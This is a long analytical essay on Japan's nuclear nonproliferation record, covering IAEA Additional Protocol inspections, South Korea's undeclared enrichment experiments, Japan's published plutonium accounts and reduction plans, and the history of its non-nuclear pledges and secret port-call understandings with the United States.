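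Companies and governments have legitimate secrets, and some knowledge about enrichment or reprocessing would help other countries build weapons. Japan can therefore ask for *managed access*, under which it agrees with the IAEA on limits to what inspectors see. For example, inspectors might take samples in a room while a machine stays covered. Japan can say in advance where it may want such limits. Inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on there, and the two sides have to agree in each case how much access that requires.

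### Why Japan went first

At Japan's suggestion, the IAEA ran trials of the protocol at two large Japanese research centres, Tokai and Oarai, from March 1998 to December 1999. Japan signed the protocol in December 1998, and the Diet approved it in July 1999. The government then amended the law on reactors so that it could require operators to provide the extra information. Japan became the first country with working power reactors to bring the protocol into force, on 16 December 1999.

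The Government of Japan's *Working Paper submitted by Japan* (2003), written for a meeting of NPT members, explained that suspicions about weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea had led to the decision by convincing Japan that safeguards needed strengthening. It also argued that states with more advanced nuclear technology should accept more responsibility and transparency, and it pressed Iran to join the protocol. Oba (2015), in *Japan-ASEAN Challenges for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security*, gives a more practical reason, that Japan follows IAEA rules consistently so that nobody suspects it of planning to acquire nuclear weapons.

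All three explanations came after the decision, so they are better evidence of how Japan justified it than of what ministers were thinking in 1998. But Oba's explanation fits the circumstances well. The dispute over the Tokai glove boxes had become public only four years before Japan signed, and Japan was building a much larger plutonium plant at Rokkasho.

Japan also had a practical reason to join early. It received more IAEA inspections than any other country. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA began designing a lighter system around 1998 for states that it judged to raise no proliferation concern. Japan therefore had the most to gain from qualifying.

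### What it cost

The protocol gave Japan 180 days to produce its first declaration. *Implementation of the Additional Protocol in Japan*, by Ogawa of the Japanese government's safeguards office, describes the work. The declaration, submitted in June 2000, covered 4,885 buildings on 151 sites. Operators wrote their entries in Japanese, and the government, rushing to meet the deadline, made many errors in translating them. The IAEA then compared the declaration with news reports and other open sources and sent back questions, some of them about information the Japanese government did not have.

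The first complementary access took place in November 2000. There were 30 in 2002, according to the science ministry, and 455 by the end of 2018, or about 25 a year. About nine in ten were to confirm that a site had no undeclared material or activity. The Nuclear Regulation Authority notes that the others can be harder to arrange, because they may involve people who have never dealt with inspectors and need the process explained. Officials from the regulator and the foreign ministry accompany the inspectors each time.

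At twenty-five visits a year, inspectors would need almost two centuries to see all 4,885 buildings if each visit covered one building. Random visits at that rate would do little to deter anyone with something to hide, so the IAEA has to choose its targets well, using the declarations, satellite pictures, trade records and published research. Japan helps by voluntarily sending the agency translated summaries of relevant news every week and of scientific papers every month. This saves the inspectors work, but a government that distrusted Japan would also want the IAEA to have its own staff who read Japanese.

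In return, Japan could urge other countries to join the protocol, as it had done. It proposed a plan in 2000 to bring more states into it, held international conferences in 2001 and 2002, and lobbied its Asian neighbours. The larger benefits depended on a favourable finding from the IAEA.

### How the IAEA reaches the broader conclusion

Once a year the IAEA reviews everything it knows about a state with both agreements: the accounts, the inspection results, the wider declarations, the visits, the samples and whatever it has found in open sources. It looks for any indication that someone has diverted declared material, or that there is undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. If it finds neither, it draws the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities.

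Japan waited four years for its first one. The IAEA's director general presented it to the Board in June 2004, for the year 2003, and Japan has received it for every year since. Many states wait longer. The Nuclear Regulation Authority summarises the agency's findings for 2025 for the 182 states that have comprehensive safeguards agreements:

| Additional Protocol in force? | States | IAEA's finding for 2025 |
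|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Yes | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of possible undeclared activities continues |
| No | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| No | 1 (Iran) | The same, but only for places that the military attacks of June 2025 did not affect |
| No | 11 | No conclusion |

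A little over half of the states with both agreements (75 of 138) received the broader conclusion. The IAEA has not yet satisfied itself that the other 63 have nothing undeclared, but it is not accusing them of hiding anything.

The broader conclusion is worded as a positive statement about all nuclear material, but it rests on finding no sign of anything wrong. Its value therefore depends on how likely inspectors were to notice such a sign if one existed. Japan is a favourable case in some ways, because inspectors have worked there constantly for decades and its officials answer their questions. It is also a difficult case, because a speck of plutonium on a wipe from Tokai, where the operator separated tonnes of it, would mean much less than one found in a country that says it has never separated any.

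### How this led to fewer routine inspections

A state that receives the broader conclusion can move to *integrated safeguards*, in which the IAEA combines its powers under both agreements and replaces some regular inspections with fewer, less predictable ones. For example, if the IAEA is confident that Japan has no secret plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, it can check the fuel less often.

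Japan began in September 2004 with ordinary power reactors, research reactors and spent fuel stores. Each year the IAEA picks one in five of the reactors that use only uranium fuel and inspects each of those on a random day, according to ATOMICA (2006), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia. Inspectors also take the inventory of every reactor when it shuts for its regular overhaul. The average number of inspections per reactor fell from six a year to about 2.4. Reactors that burn MOX still get a visit every three months, because fresh MOX contains separated plutonium.

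The new system reached Rokkasho and Tokai in 2008 and every remaining facility in Japan by January 2011. Operators had to accept short-notice visits in place of the regular ones, and they practised for them.

It's hard to tell how much inspection work integrated safeguards saved overall. According to ATOMICA, routine inspections in Japan rose from 2,247 person-days in 2003 to 2,460 in 2004, with the effort concentrated on plants that handled a lot of plutonium, but integrated safeguards had been running for only four months of that period. Japan's own inspectors, who mostly inspect when the IAEA does, spent 2,311 person-days in 2002 and 1,638 in 2019. But by 2019 the Fukushima accident had shut many reactors, and Tokai had stopped reprocessing. The clearest saving was at uranium-fuelled reactors, where the material is furthest from being usable in a weapon.

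The IAEA inspects less because it believes there is no hidden plant. If that belief were wrong, it would be checking spent fuel less often in a country where it ought to check more. The agency reviews its conclusion every year partly for this reason, but an error could last until the plant was discovered.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea shows that the protocol can reveal hidden activities in a country that few people were worried about. It had been under comprehensive safeguards since 1975 and had agreed with North Korea in a 1991 joint declaration that neither would possess enrichment or reprocessing facilities, as Arms Control Today reported. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, most analysts had assumed that an American ally with a large nuclear industry would keep strictly to the rules because it gained so much from a clean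 reputation.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes two main discoveries. One began in November 1997, when inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in environmental samples from shielded chambers next to a research reactor in Seoul. Nothing South Korea had declared could explain them. Because the method was new, the agency was cautious and did not raise the matter until December 1999. South Korea admitted nothing. After another set of samples gave the same result, the agency asked again in December 2003.

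On 31 March 2004 South Korea acknowledged that scientists had irradiated 2.5 kg of uranium in the reactor in 1981 and dissolved it the next year to study how to separate the plutonium. South Korea had reported the uranium to the IAEA as discarded and never irradiated. The irradiated uranium had contained about 0.7 g of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, but about 98 per cent of that plutonium was plutonium-239, making it purer than weapons-grade.

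The other discovery concerned lasers that can enrich uranium. The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. The country's Additional Protocol came into force on 19 February 2004. In March, South Korea let inspectors in but would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration, and it continued to say that the laser work involved no nuclear material.

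That declaration arrived on 23 August. In it, South Korea disclosed that scientists had used the lasers in 2000 to make 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The enrichment averaged about 10 per cent and peaked at 77 per cent. The government said that it had learned of the experiments only in June, two months before the declaration, and that the institute's president alone had authorised them.

Inspectors then learned that South Korea had also made about 154 kg of uranium metal in the 1980s. Some of this work became known only because of the IAEA's checks. The agency could not confirm the amount because the laboratories no longer existed.

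In November 2004 the Board called South Korea's failure to report this work a "serious concern", noted that the quantities were not significant, and said that the case demonstrated the usefulness of the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA (2004). The last point is fair for the enrichment work. Before the protocol, South Korea could simply refuse a visit. Afterwards it had to submit a written declaration, knowing that inspectors could come and take swipe samples from the equipment. The protocol deserves less credit for exposing the plutonium experiment. Inspectors took the first samples more than six years before the protocol came into force, though South Korea admitted the experiment only about six weeks after it did.

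If South Korea's account is true, its government had been giving the IAEA false assurances without knowing it. Japan's government could make the same mistake, since Ogawa found that the IAEA sometimes asked about things in Japan that officials had not heard of. A declaration covers only what a government knows about its own laboratories. But after South Korea's government became obliged to write one, it discovered for itself what its scientists had done.

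### What inspectors still cannot reach

The declarations cover nuclear material and the industry that produces and processes it, but not the other parts of a bomb. A team that designed a warhead on computers, or tested the conventional explosives for one, would leave no uranium or plutonium for a wipe to pick up, and Japan would not have to include the team's work in the research it declares. This affects warning time, because the IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks assumes that the rest of the weapon is ready, and the protocol gives inspectors no regular way to check whether it is.

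Equipment with more than one use is another difficulty. After 2004 South Korea went on developing lasers to separate non-nuclear materials, and the IAEA noted that they could be suitable for enriching uranium. Inspectors can check that nobody is using such lasers on uranium today, but they have no grounds for stopping the work and cannot determine what a future government might want to do with the technology.

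Oba points out that safeguards work only with the support of the inspected country, which a government determined to build weapons may withhold. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003, after lobbying by Japan and others. It applied the protocol provisionally for a time but stopped in 2021, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025).

States that never joined the protocol have been careful to keep joining voluntary. According to the *Hiroshima Report 2018* (Hiroshima for Peace, 2018), the IAEA's members in 2017 welcomed an assurance about the agency's newer way of planning inspections, which looks at a country as a whole. The agency would not use it to obtain anything that only the protocol entitles it to. Japan has accepted the protocol, but as a supplement to its safeguards agreement, so if it left the NPT, inspectors would lose their right to look for hidden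 plants at the same time as their right to check the declared ones.

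## Japan's published plutonium accounts

Other governments see little of what IAEA inspectors measure in Japan beyond the agency's yearly conclusion. But since 1994 the Japanese government has published its own account of the country's separated plutonium, covering how much there is, where it is and what changed during the year. Outsiders can check the figures against earlier years and compare Japan's plans for the plutonium with what it later did.

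### What nine countries agreed to publish

Japan published its first report in the year that nine countries began discussing how to be more open about plutonium. The nine were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. In December 1997 they adopted the Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium, which the IAEA published in 1998 in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (INFCIRC/549).

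The Guidelines are voluntary. Each government wrote to the IAEA to describe the policies it had decided to adopt, and asked the agency to pass the letter on to its members. The policies apply to civil plutonium outside spent fuel, and to military plutonium only after a government has declared that it no longer needs the material for defence. Governments are to keep measured accounts and guard the plutonium. They must also get formal assurances of peaceful use before sending more than 50 grams a year to a country without nuclear weapons. And they undertake to publish:

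- occasional statements of their strategy for nuclear fuel, with general plans for their plutonium
- a yearly statement of their separated plutonium
- a yearly estimate of the plutonium in their spent civil fuel

The Guidelines do not require any country to reduce its plutonium holdings, and they are vague about how much is too much. Governments should take into account the importance of balancing supply and demand "as soon as practical", but demand includes "reasonable working stocks", which the text does not define.

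The yearly statement is a short form on which governments report four main figures to the nearest 100 kg. Rounding can hide up to 50 kg in each figure, or about six significant quantities. The form can therefore show whether a country's stock is growing, but not whether someone has taken enough plutonium for a bomb.

Japan sent its first statement in December 1997, with figures for the end of 1996, and the IAEA lists a filing from Japan for every year from then to 2024. The report Japan publishes at home is much more detailed. The Cabinet Office gives the figures in kilograms, divides them by type of facility and by company, and shows how much plutonium Japan recovered, made into fuel and irradiated during the year. It also lists small losses and the material unaccounted for, none of which the Guidelines require.

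### Reading the figures for 2025

The report of August 2026 puts Japan's separated plutonium at 44.4 tonnes, the same as a year earlier, although where it was held had changed.

| Location | End of 2024 (kg) | End of 2025 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3,784 | 3,781 |
| Fuel fabrication plant in Japan | 3,908 | 3,907 |
| Reactors and research facilities in Japan | 941 | 2,224 |
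| **Total in Japan** | **8,634** | **9,911** |
| Britain | 21,713 | 21,693 |
| France | 14,079 | 12,788 |
| **Total** | **44,426** | **44,392** |

The stock inside Japan rose by about 15 per cent because Kansai Electric, a power company, received MOX fuel from France for its Takahama power station. The balance for the year is:

8,634 kg + 1,283 kg of MOX fuel − 5 kg of other changes = 9,912 kg

The published total is 9,911 kg, and the difference is due to rounding. About 2.3 kg of the 5 kg was radioactive decay, and a net 0.1 kg went into waste. The other 2.7 kg was material unaccounted for, because operators measured 3.2 kg less than their books showed at the reprocessing plants and 0.5 kg more at the fuel plant. The Cabinet Office writes a shortfall as a negative number, the reverse of the usual convention, which matters when comparing these figures with the IAEA's.

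The fuel from France came as 32 assemblies, so each contained about 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities. The shipment increased the plutonium held in Japan by 15 per cent, a figure that critics could cite. But Japan has promised to burn its plutonium, and to do that it has to bring the plutonium home as fuel.

The stocks abroad fell by slightly more than the amount shipped, which Hajime Matsukubo attributes to radioactive decay in a note for CNIC (Matsukubo, in *Reference Material*). About 12 per cent of reactor-grade plutonium is plutonium-241, half of which decays in a little over 14 years. Over the year, Japan's stock in Britain shrank by 20 kg although nobody used any of it.

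At the end of 2016, Japan owned 95 per cent of all the separated plutonium held by countries without nuclear weapons, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Aiming for reduction in plutonium stocks and adoption of new international norms* (2019). Britain, France, Russia and the United States, which all have nuclear weapons, each have more plutonium on their territory than there is in Japan.

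### From "no surplus" to a smaller stock

Japan has promised for decades not to accumulate plutonium it does not need, but the wording of the promise has changed. In its December 1997 letter to the IAEA, reproduced in Green Action's *Comparison of 3 Japanese Government/Atomic Energy Commission (JAEC) Decisions* (2006), the government said Japan would not hold plutonium "beyond the amount required to implement the program". It called this the principle of no surplus plutonium.

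In August 2003, with Rokkasho about to begin test runs, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Basic Principles for the Utilization of Plutonium in Japan* (2003) defined surplus plutonium as "plutonium for no specific purpose". A commitment to hold no surplus is easier to meet under this definition than under the 1997 wording, which raises the question of how much plutonium the programme needs. Under the 2003 definition, a company can keep any amount as long as it intends to burn it one day. To make the purposes more concrete, the Commission required power companies to publish a plan every year, before separating any plutonium, that stated who owned the plutonium, how much there was, and where and roughly when they would use it.

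Some of the plutonium has long had a stated purpose but remains unused. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's report for 2012, Tokyo Electric had 205 kg in fresh fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power station, and Chubu Electric had 213 kg at Hamaoka. Both companies still reported the same amounts at the end of 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) holds at least 4.4 tonnes at its fuel plant, fast reactors and laboratories, and its plan lists the amount it will use over the next three years as "undecided". The agency says this is because its experimental reactor Joyo is still waiting for the regulator's approval. Even so, a neighbouring country might reasonably ask what specific purpose this plutonium has.

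By July 2018 the United States was pressing Japan to reduce the stock, and the Associated Press (2018) wrote that the promise "increasingly sounds empty" because so few reactors that could burn plutonium had restarted. On 31 July the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The Basic Principles on Japan's Utilization of Plutonium* (2018) committed Japan to reducing the stock for the first time, and to not letting it rise above its current level. The government was to:

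1. approve reprocessing only as far as reactors needed the plutonium for MOX fuel
2. instruct companies to keep as little plutonium as possible between reprocessing and use
3. work on reducing the stock abroad, partly by getting companies to cooperate
4. consider every option, including disposal, for research plutonium without an immediate use
5. expand storage for spent fuel

The Commission also asked the power companies and JAEA to publish new plans every fiscal year.

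Suzuki and Takubo (2018), in *Japan's new policy on its plutonium stockpile*, welcomed the change but doubted it would guarantee a reduction. The industry ministry could limit how much plutonium Rokkasho separated, but the government had no legal power to make companies burn it faster. The Commission had also not defined the minimum stock that companies needed. Suzuki and Takubo were more encouraged by the mention of disposal, because the government had until then described its plutonium only as a resource.

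So far Japan has kept the promise. Its stock fell from 47.3 tonnes at the end of 2017 to 44.4 tonnes now, about 6 per cent. But the ceiling has been easy to respect since 2018, because Tokai has closed and Rokkasho has not opened. The stock had reached 47.8 tonnes in 2014, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission. Part of the growth in those years came from Britain, which credited Japan with plutonium from fuel that Japan had sent there long before. CNIC's *Reference material* records that Britain allocated Japan another 393 kg in 2017, although the British plant had already finished reprocessing Japan's fuel.

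### Whether the plans add up

The power companies and JAEA now publish three-year plans each February, and the Commission gives its opinion in March. The table shows the forecast in the Commission's March 2026 opinion (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 2026). Japanese fiscal years begin in April, so fiscal 2028 ends in March 2029.

| Fiscal year | Recovered at Rokkasho, at most (t) | Used in reactors (t) | Stock at end of year (t) |
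|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 44.4 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 43.6 |
| 2028 | 1.4 | 0 | 45.0 |

The Commission called the plan for fiscal 2026 a reasonable outlook. It expects the later rise to be temporary, since the operators say that plutonium from Rokkasho takes about four years to reach a power station as finished fuel. Such a delay is a fair consideration for any programme that recycles plutonium, but at the rate planned for 2030, 3.2 tonnes a year, four years of output would be about 13 tonnes, more than all the separated plutonium now in Japan. If the Commission accepts four years as normal, the "minimum necessary" stock could be very large.

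Japan uses plutonium much more slowly than this. *The Status Report of Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) shows that its reactors irradiated 631 kg in 2023 and none in 2024. They irradiated none in 2025 either. Four reactors that can burn MOX were operating, but the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2025) explained that their owners had no MOX fuel to load. The fuel that has since arrived is all for Takahama. The owners of the other two reactors, at Ikata and Genkai, still had none at the end of 2025.

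Suzuki and Takubo estimated that the four reactors could together burn about two tonnes of plutonium a year. Making the fuel is an obstacle as well as the shortage of reactors, because Britain, which holds nearly half of Japan's plutonium, had no plant that could turn it into fuel when they wrote. Even with no new reprocessing, Japan would need more than 60 years to burn 44.4 tonnes at 0.7 tonnes a year, or about 22 years at two tonnes.

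Japan's plutonium stock would be harder to reduce once the Rokkasho reprocessing plant was running. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites a calculation by Shutaro Takeda that Japan would then need at least 13 reactors burning MOX to reduce the stock by much. Matsukubo reports that the power companies plan to send about 400 tonnes of spent fuel to France for reprocessing in the late 2020s, and thinks the real purpose is to make room in their storage pools. That fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so it could add some four tonnes to Japan's stock in France.

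Arms Control Today (2018) argued that burning more MOX was the wrong way to reduce Japan's plutonium stock. It cited a survey of seven countries that had used or made MOX fuel commercially, which found that five had decided to stop because of cost, safety or public opposition. It also argued that Japan was unlikely to be able to increase its use of MOX quickly, and the record since then supports this.

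In 2018 Rokkasho's operator expected to finish the reprocessing plant in fiscal 2021 and the MOX plant a year later, but the work has been delayed. If it had met that schedule, Japan would probably have more plutonium now, because its reactors have used so little.

The plans are therefore credible as forecasts for the coming year, when they mostly predict that little will happen, but much less convincing as a way of getting rid of the plutonium. Even if the stock did not grow in fiscal 2029, separating 3.2 tonnes and burning 0.7 in fiscal 2030 would take it to 47.5 tonnes, just above the level that Japan promised in 2018 not to exceed. The industry ministry could prevent this by approving less reprocessing, but Rokkasho would then have to run below its planned output.

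### The 640 kg in a stopped reactor

The Japan Times (June 2014) reported that Japan had left 640 kg of plutonium, or 80 significant quantities, out of the figures it sent to the IAEA in 2012 and 2013. The plutonium was in MOX fuel that Kyushu Electric had loaded into Unit 3 of its Genkai power station on 9–12 March 2011, while the reactor was shut for a regular check. The Fukushima disaster began on 11 March, and the reactor did not restart. Kyushu Electric removed the fuel, still unirradiated, in March 2013.

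For two years the fuel was missing from every category of separated plutonium in Japan's reports. Masafumi Takubo, co-author of the 2018 critique, found the gap and published it on his website, according to IPFM's *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014). The Atomic Energy Commission replied that it did not have to report the fuel, because it counted fuel inside a reactor as "being used". Experts quoted by The Japan Times called the gap an "inappropriate omission".

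The government's defence has some basis, because its report for 2012 included the fuel in a reference column for plutonium inside reactors, where Genkai's figure was 1,317 kg. A year later that figure had fallen by exactly 640 kg, to 677 kg, so a careful reader could find the fuel. But the rule was a poor one, because unirradiated fuel is not protected by radioactive waste, and its plutonium would be as useful to someone who wanted it whether the fuel was in a stopped reactor or in storage. The published statements are separate from the accounts that IAEA inspectors check, so the omission is not evidence that anyone had lost track of the fuel.

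In September 2014 the government added the 640 kg to its total for the end of 2013, and The Japan Times (2014) reported the new figure. IPFM's *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (2014) describes the addition as a correction, but the Cabinet Office's report for 2013 entered it as an increase that occurred when the fuel was removed from the reactor, and left the 2012 figure unchanged. Anyone using the old totals to follow the trend therefore has to add 640 kg to the 2012 figure. The government has since improved the definition, and its current reports count MOX fuel as separated plutonium until it is irradiated, even if it is already in a reactor.

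The episode embarrassed Japan, but it is also a good argument for publishing detailed accounts. An independent analyst could find the mistake because Japan had published figures for each reactor.

### Figures that Japan has merged

Matsukubo complains that Japan has since made such checks harder. Starting with its accounts for the end of 2022, the government stopped giving separate figures for the reprocessing plants at Rokkasho and Tokai and now combines what their two operators hold. Little has changed at either plant recently, but he expects the accounts to become more obscure if Rokkasho opens and power stations burn more MOX.

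The report for 2013 was more detailed than the latest one. It listed 3,611 kg of plutonium at Rokkasho and 748 kg at Tokai, and stated how much at each plant was still in solution and how much was already powder. It also named the reactors that held fresh fuel, whereas the latest report names only the companies.

Combining the plants' figures can also hide discrepancies. In 2013 operators measured 1.7 kg less plutonium at Tokai than their books showed, and 1.2 kg more at Rokkasho. A combined figure would have shown a shortfall of only 0.5 kg. Both differences were small, but outsiders will most want to see Rokkasho's own figure once the plant is handling several tonnes a year.

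In the government's defence, the Cabinet Office describes its report as voluntarily more detailed than the Guidelines require, and this is still true. The new format also does not reduce what the IAEA receives, because operators report to the agency plant by plant. Independent analysts and other governments do lose detail, and they are the audience for whom Japan publishes the accounts. The Commission itself has asked for more detail in a related area. In March 2026 it told the power companies to show separately, in their plans, the plutonium they hold and use at home and abroad.

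### Proposals to put excess plutonium out of reach

More detailed accounts would show how much plutonium Japan has without reducing the amount. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's working group, which included former diplomats and former members of the Atomic Energy Commission, therefore proposed in 2019 that Japan place its "excess" plutonium in IAEA custody. Japan could have it back after confirming a plan to use it, and experts appointed jointly by Japan and the agency could judge whether the plan was reasonable. Japan would also control the pace of reprocessing until the excess was gone.

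The difficulty is deciding what counts as excess. The group considered four definitions, and the current figures show how much depends on the choice:

- **Everything above a reasonable working stock.** The amount depends on a level that nobody has set.
- **Plutonium with no plan for use within about three years.** Companies plan to use 1.4 tonnes by March 2029, so about 43 tonnes would qualify.
- **Whatever the holders themselves call excess.** If they chose the plutonium abroad, it would be 34.5 tonnes.
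- **The whole stock,** or 44.4 tonnes.

The group preferred the working-stock definition, with the Japanese government setting the level after consulting IAEA experts. This would suit a government that wants to go on recycling plutonium, but it could also leave the proposal with no practical effect. If Japan claimed four years of Rokkasho's planned output as its working stock, it could keep all 9.9 tonnes now in the country. But while Rokkasho is closed, Japan needs very little working stock, so the government could agree to a low level now without giving up much.

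International custody would matter most if Japan left the NPT and inspectors lost their right to check the plutonium. A government that wanted the material would first have to take it from an international agency, and other countries would notice at once. The agency could not stop the government by force, so a store outside Japan would give more assurance than one inside. Because most of Japan's plutonium is already in Britain and France, custody would make the most difference to the 9.9 tonnes in Japan.

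Japan could also give some of its plutonium away. Britain had offered to take ownership of foreign plutonium stored there, and by January 2017 it had done so for 8.5 tonnes, according to Suzuki and Takubo. They thought that transferring Japan's share would benefit both countries and avoid shipping it halfway around the world. Japan still owns 21.7 tonnes in Britain, and giving that up would reduce its stock by nearly half. Its reactors would take about 30 years to burn as much at the planned rate of 0.7 tonnes a year. Japan has given up a smaller amount before. In 2014 the United States agreed to take 331 kg from a Japanese research facility, and Japan's accounts show its research holdings falling from 444 kg at the end of 2013 to 113 kg now.

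The government's policy is still to use the plutonium as fuel, and the Commission's latest opinion asks companies to "intensify their efforts" to do so. The recommendations met some resistance even within the working group. Yutaka Sagayama, an adviser to JAEA's president, asked the foundation not to list him as a supporter.

### China's missing figures

The working group also wanted to strengthen the Guidelines by asking other countries to commit, as Japan did in 2018, to reducing their stocks, reprocessing only to meet a clear demand, and publishing their plans beforehand. But a stricter text would not help if governments ignored it, and China has stopped sending even the figures it originally agreed to publish.

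China's last statement on the IAEA's list dates from September 2017 and covers the end of 2016. It declared 0.04 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, or about five significant quantities, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Moves to Reduce Plutonium Reserves Amid International Concern*. The Cabinet Office's table for the end of 2024 describes China's figures as "Unreported", which makes eight years without a statement. The figures stopped when they were about to become more important, because by 2019 China was building a commercial-scale reprocessing plant with French cooperation, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

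The Japanese table is slightly unfair to China because it also marks China's figure for plutonium in spent fuel as unreported, though China never agreed to publish that figure. In its letter of December 1997, China committed only to statements of strategy and yearly figures for separated plutonium. Japan's report for 2013 made this distinction correctly. The United States has also missed a year. The table for the end of 2023 had no figures for it either, though it did report for 2024.

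Unlike Japan, China already has nuclear weapons, so its civil plutonium raises the question of how quickly it could build more. Other governments cannot estimate that from published civil figures because China publishes none. Chinese critics can say that Japan has more than 40 tonnes of plutonium because Japan publishes the number every year.

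## Pledges and laws against nuclear weapons

Inspections and published accounts cannot show what a future cabinet will do with Japan's plutonium, so other governments can rely only on Japan's promises. These are a law, a treaty and a policy of not possessing, making or allowing nuclear weapons into the country. By late 2026 the Japanese government was considering an exception to the ban on allowing them in.

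### A law, a treaty and a policy

Article 2 of Japan's *Atomic Energy Basic Act* (1955), in the government's English version on Japanese Law Translation, limits the use of nuclear energy to peaceful purposes and requires democratic management and publication of the results. A secret weapons programme would therefore violate both the limit to peaceful purposes and the publication requirement. But the Act does not define "peaceful purposes", and its main provisions do not mention weapons. It is also an ordinary statute, which the Diet can amend by a normal vote.

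The NPT is a promise to other countries, and Japan could leave it only openly, on three months' notice.

The Three Non-Nuclear Principles have the least legal force. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato stated them in the Diet in December 1967 and made them part of a wider nuclear policy the next year. The lower house endorsed them in 1971, but its resolution did not make them law, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) notes. The cabinet's 2022 National Security Strategy states that the policy of adhering to them will not change, but a later cabinet can approve a different strategy without a vote in the Diet.

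| Commitment | What would undo it | Japanese nuclear weapons | American nuclear weapons in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Basic Act (1955) | A vote in the Diet | Banned, as a use that is not peaceful | Not mentioned |
| NPT (ratified 1976) | Three months' notice | Banned | Allowed if the United States keeps control of them, as Washington and its allies read the treaty |
| Three Non-Nuclear Principles (1967) | A cabinet decision | Banned | Banned |

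Japan would have to abandon all three commitments to build a bomb openly. Only the principles keep American weapons out.

### How a pledge can reassure

A promise is easy to make, so other governments need some reason to believe it. One reason is that if prime ministers repeat a pledge for decades to voters who care about it, the one who drops it risks losing an election. Political scientists call this an audience cost, and it can restrain even a leader who never believed in the pledge.

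A pledge also shapes how a country's institutions work. A Japanese government that wanted a bomb would need the help, or at least the silence, of regulators, power companies, scientists and local politicians who have spent their careers assuming that Japan will not build one. Any of them could object in public, and local politicians are already objecting to relaxing Japan's non-nuclear principles. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (6 December 2026) reported that between October 2025 and October 2026 the upper house received nearly 300 statements from local assemblies asking the government to uphold the principles or make them law.

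Such obstacles can slow a determined government but cannot stop it. The political scientist Llewelyn Hughes (2007), who studied the barriers to a Japanese bomb, rejects the idea that Japan is hedging, but he still holds that the "formal barriers to nuclearization are surmountable" (quoted in Samuels and Schoff).

It also matters whether outsiders can check that a government is keeping its word. The IAEA's findings are some evidence that Japan is keeping its promises not to make or possess nuclear weapons. But the IAEA does not inspect American warships, and the United States has a policy of neither confirming nor denying where its nuclear weapons are. Anyone who relied on the third principle therefore had to take the word of the two governments, and for much of the Cold War the Japanese government was not telling the truth.

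### Nuclear-armed ships in Japanese ports

The deception began before the principles were adopted. When the two countries revised their security treaty in 1960, the United States agreed to consult Japan before introducing nuclear weapons. Declassified American records, which Wampler (2009) edited for the National Security Archive, show that American officials took "introducing" to mean placing or installing weapons on Japanese territory. Under this definition, a warship that called at a Japanese port with nuclear weapons on board was only in transit, so its visit required no consultation.

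It is unclear how well Japanese ministers understood this at first. In April 1963 the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, went over the point with the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira. Ohira had no Japanese copy of the agreed record, so Reischauer took him through the English one. According to Reischauer's cable, Ohira accepted that "introduction" in this sense did not apply to weapons on ships passing through Japanese waters. The American defence secretary wrote in 1972 that no Japanese government had challenged this reading since.

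Japan had therefore been tolerating such visits for several years when Sato promised not to permit the introduction of nuclear weapons. His government and its successors told the Diet that such port calls would need prior consultation, and that because the United States had never requested it, no nuclear weapons had come in. But the American definition of introduction did not cover port calls, so the lack of a request was not evidence that visiting ships carried no nuclear weapons.

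Sato also made a secret arrangement over Okinawa, the southern island group that the United States governed until 1972. His private envoy, Kei Wakaizumi, described in his memoirs how Sato and President Nixon agreed in November 1969 that the United States would remove its nuclear weapons from Okinawa but could bring them back in an emergency.

American officials knew how much damage disclosure could do. A January 1972 State Department paper called the ship visits "potentially the most disruptive issue in our bilateral relations". Reischauer described the understanding to a Japanese newspaper in 1981, but governments led by the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) kept denying it.

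The party lost power in 2009, and the new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an investigation. Tanaka (2010) reported its findings in *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift*. The expert panel confirmed a tacit agreement on port calls and concluded that the government had offered "dishonest explanations, including lies, from beginning to end". It declined to call the Okinawa arrangement a secret pact because the arrangement probably did not go far beyond what the two leaders had said publicly in 1969. The panel found that many key documents were missing. Okada said that Japan could no longer state clearly that nuclear weapons had never been brought in.

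This record greatly weakens the third principle as a source of reassurance, because the pledge restricted what Japanese ministers could admit more than what American ships carried. Ministers lied for decades to avoid the public backlash that breaking the pledge would have brought. But they would have faced that backlash only if they were found out, and they could be fairly sure that the United States would keep quiet.

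It probably had some effect. In 1972 American diplomats worried that basing an aircraft carrier permanently at Yokosuka, south of Tokyo, would force Japan to ask what was on board. The records also concern only American weapons, and contain no sign that Japan broke its promises not to make or possess its own. Port calls became less of a problem after 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from its ships.

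### Secret studies and the constitution

While Sato was promising that Japan would not make nuclear weapons, his government was secretly studying whether it could make them. Officials had ordered the work after China's first nuclear test in 1964. A 1968 report on technology and cost concluded that Japan could build a small number of bombs without difficulty. A second report, in 1970, considered the politics and advised against building them.

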